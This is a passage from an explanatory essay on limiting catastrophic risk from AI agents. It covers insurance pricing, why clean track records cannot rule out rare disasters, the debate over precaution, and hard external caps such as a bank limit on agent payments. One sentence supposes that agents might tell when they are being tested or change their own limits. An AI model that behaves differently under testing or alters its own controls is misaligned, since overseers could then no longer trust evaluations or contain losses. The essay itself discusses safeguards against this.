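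Insurance prices could eventually be a good guide to ordinary agent errors, but they are a poor guide to catastrophes. Insurers protect themselves by capping what each policy pays and excluding losses that might occur together, so premiums reflect only the covered losses below the cap. Even the premium on an uncapped policy would understate a disaster on the scale that Amodei fears, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, because a bankrupt insurer wouldn't pay the full claim.

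### Precaution and its limits

Clean records are even less useful for ruling out catastrophes. Suppose the illustrative firm wants to show that its agents' chance of causing a $1 billion disaster adds less than $1,000 a day to its expected harm. At 200,000 actions a day, the chance per action has to be below 1 in 200 billion. By the rule of three, the firm would need 600 billion actions without a disaster, which would take more than 8,000 years.

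When failure rates are unknown, an expected-value calculation would rest mostly on a guess, and a catastrophe may leave no opportunity to correct that guess. This is the main argument for precaution, which means restricting an activity that might cause a catastrophe without waiting for evidence of how likely it is.

Critics reply that a rule this strict would forbid almost everything. Nobody has a record of 600 billion actions without a failure for a calendar agent either, or for the human employees it replaces. Refusing to use agents can also lead to disaster, for instance if a hospital misses an outbreak that an agent would have spotted, or a company fixes security flaws too slowly. A rule that forbids any choice whose worst case nobody can rule out would therefore forbid both using the agent and not using it.

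The reply is convincing against precaution as a general rule, but less so when somebody can describe a specific route to catastrophe and block it cheaply. If a firm's agents can make payments, the firm can have its bank refuse any transfer that would take their daily total above $100,000. That caps losses through payments at $100,000 a day, however often the agents fail and whether or not they can tell when they are being tested, as long as they can't change the limit themselves. Below the limit, the firm can go back to comparing costs with expected harm. This approach is much harder to apply to an agent that can write and run code on the open internet, because nobody can list all the routes to disaster. The case for withholding access until the evidence improves is much stronger there.
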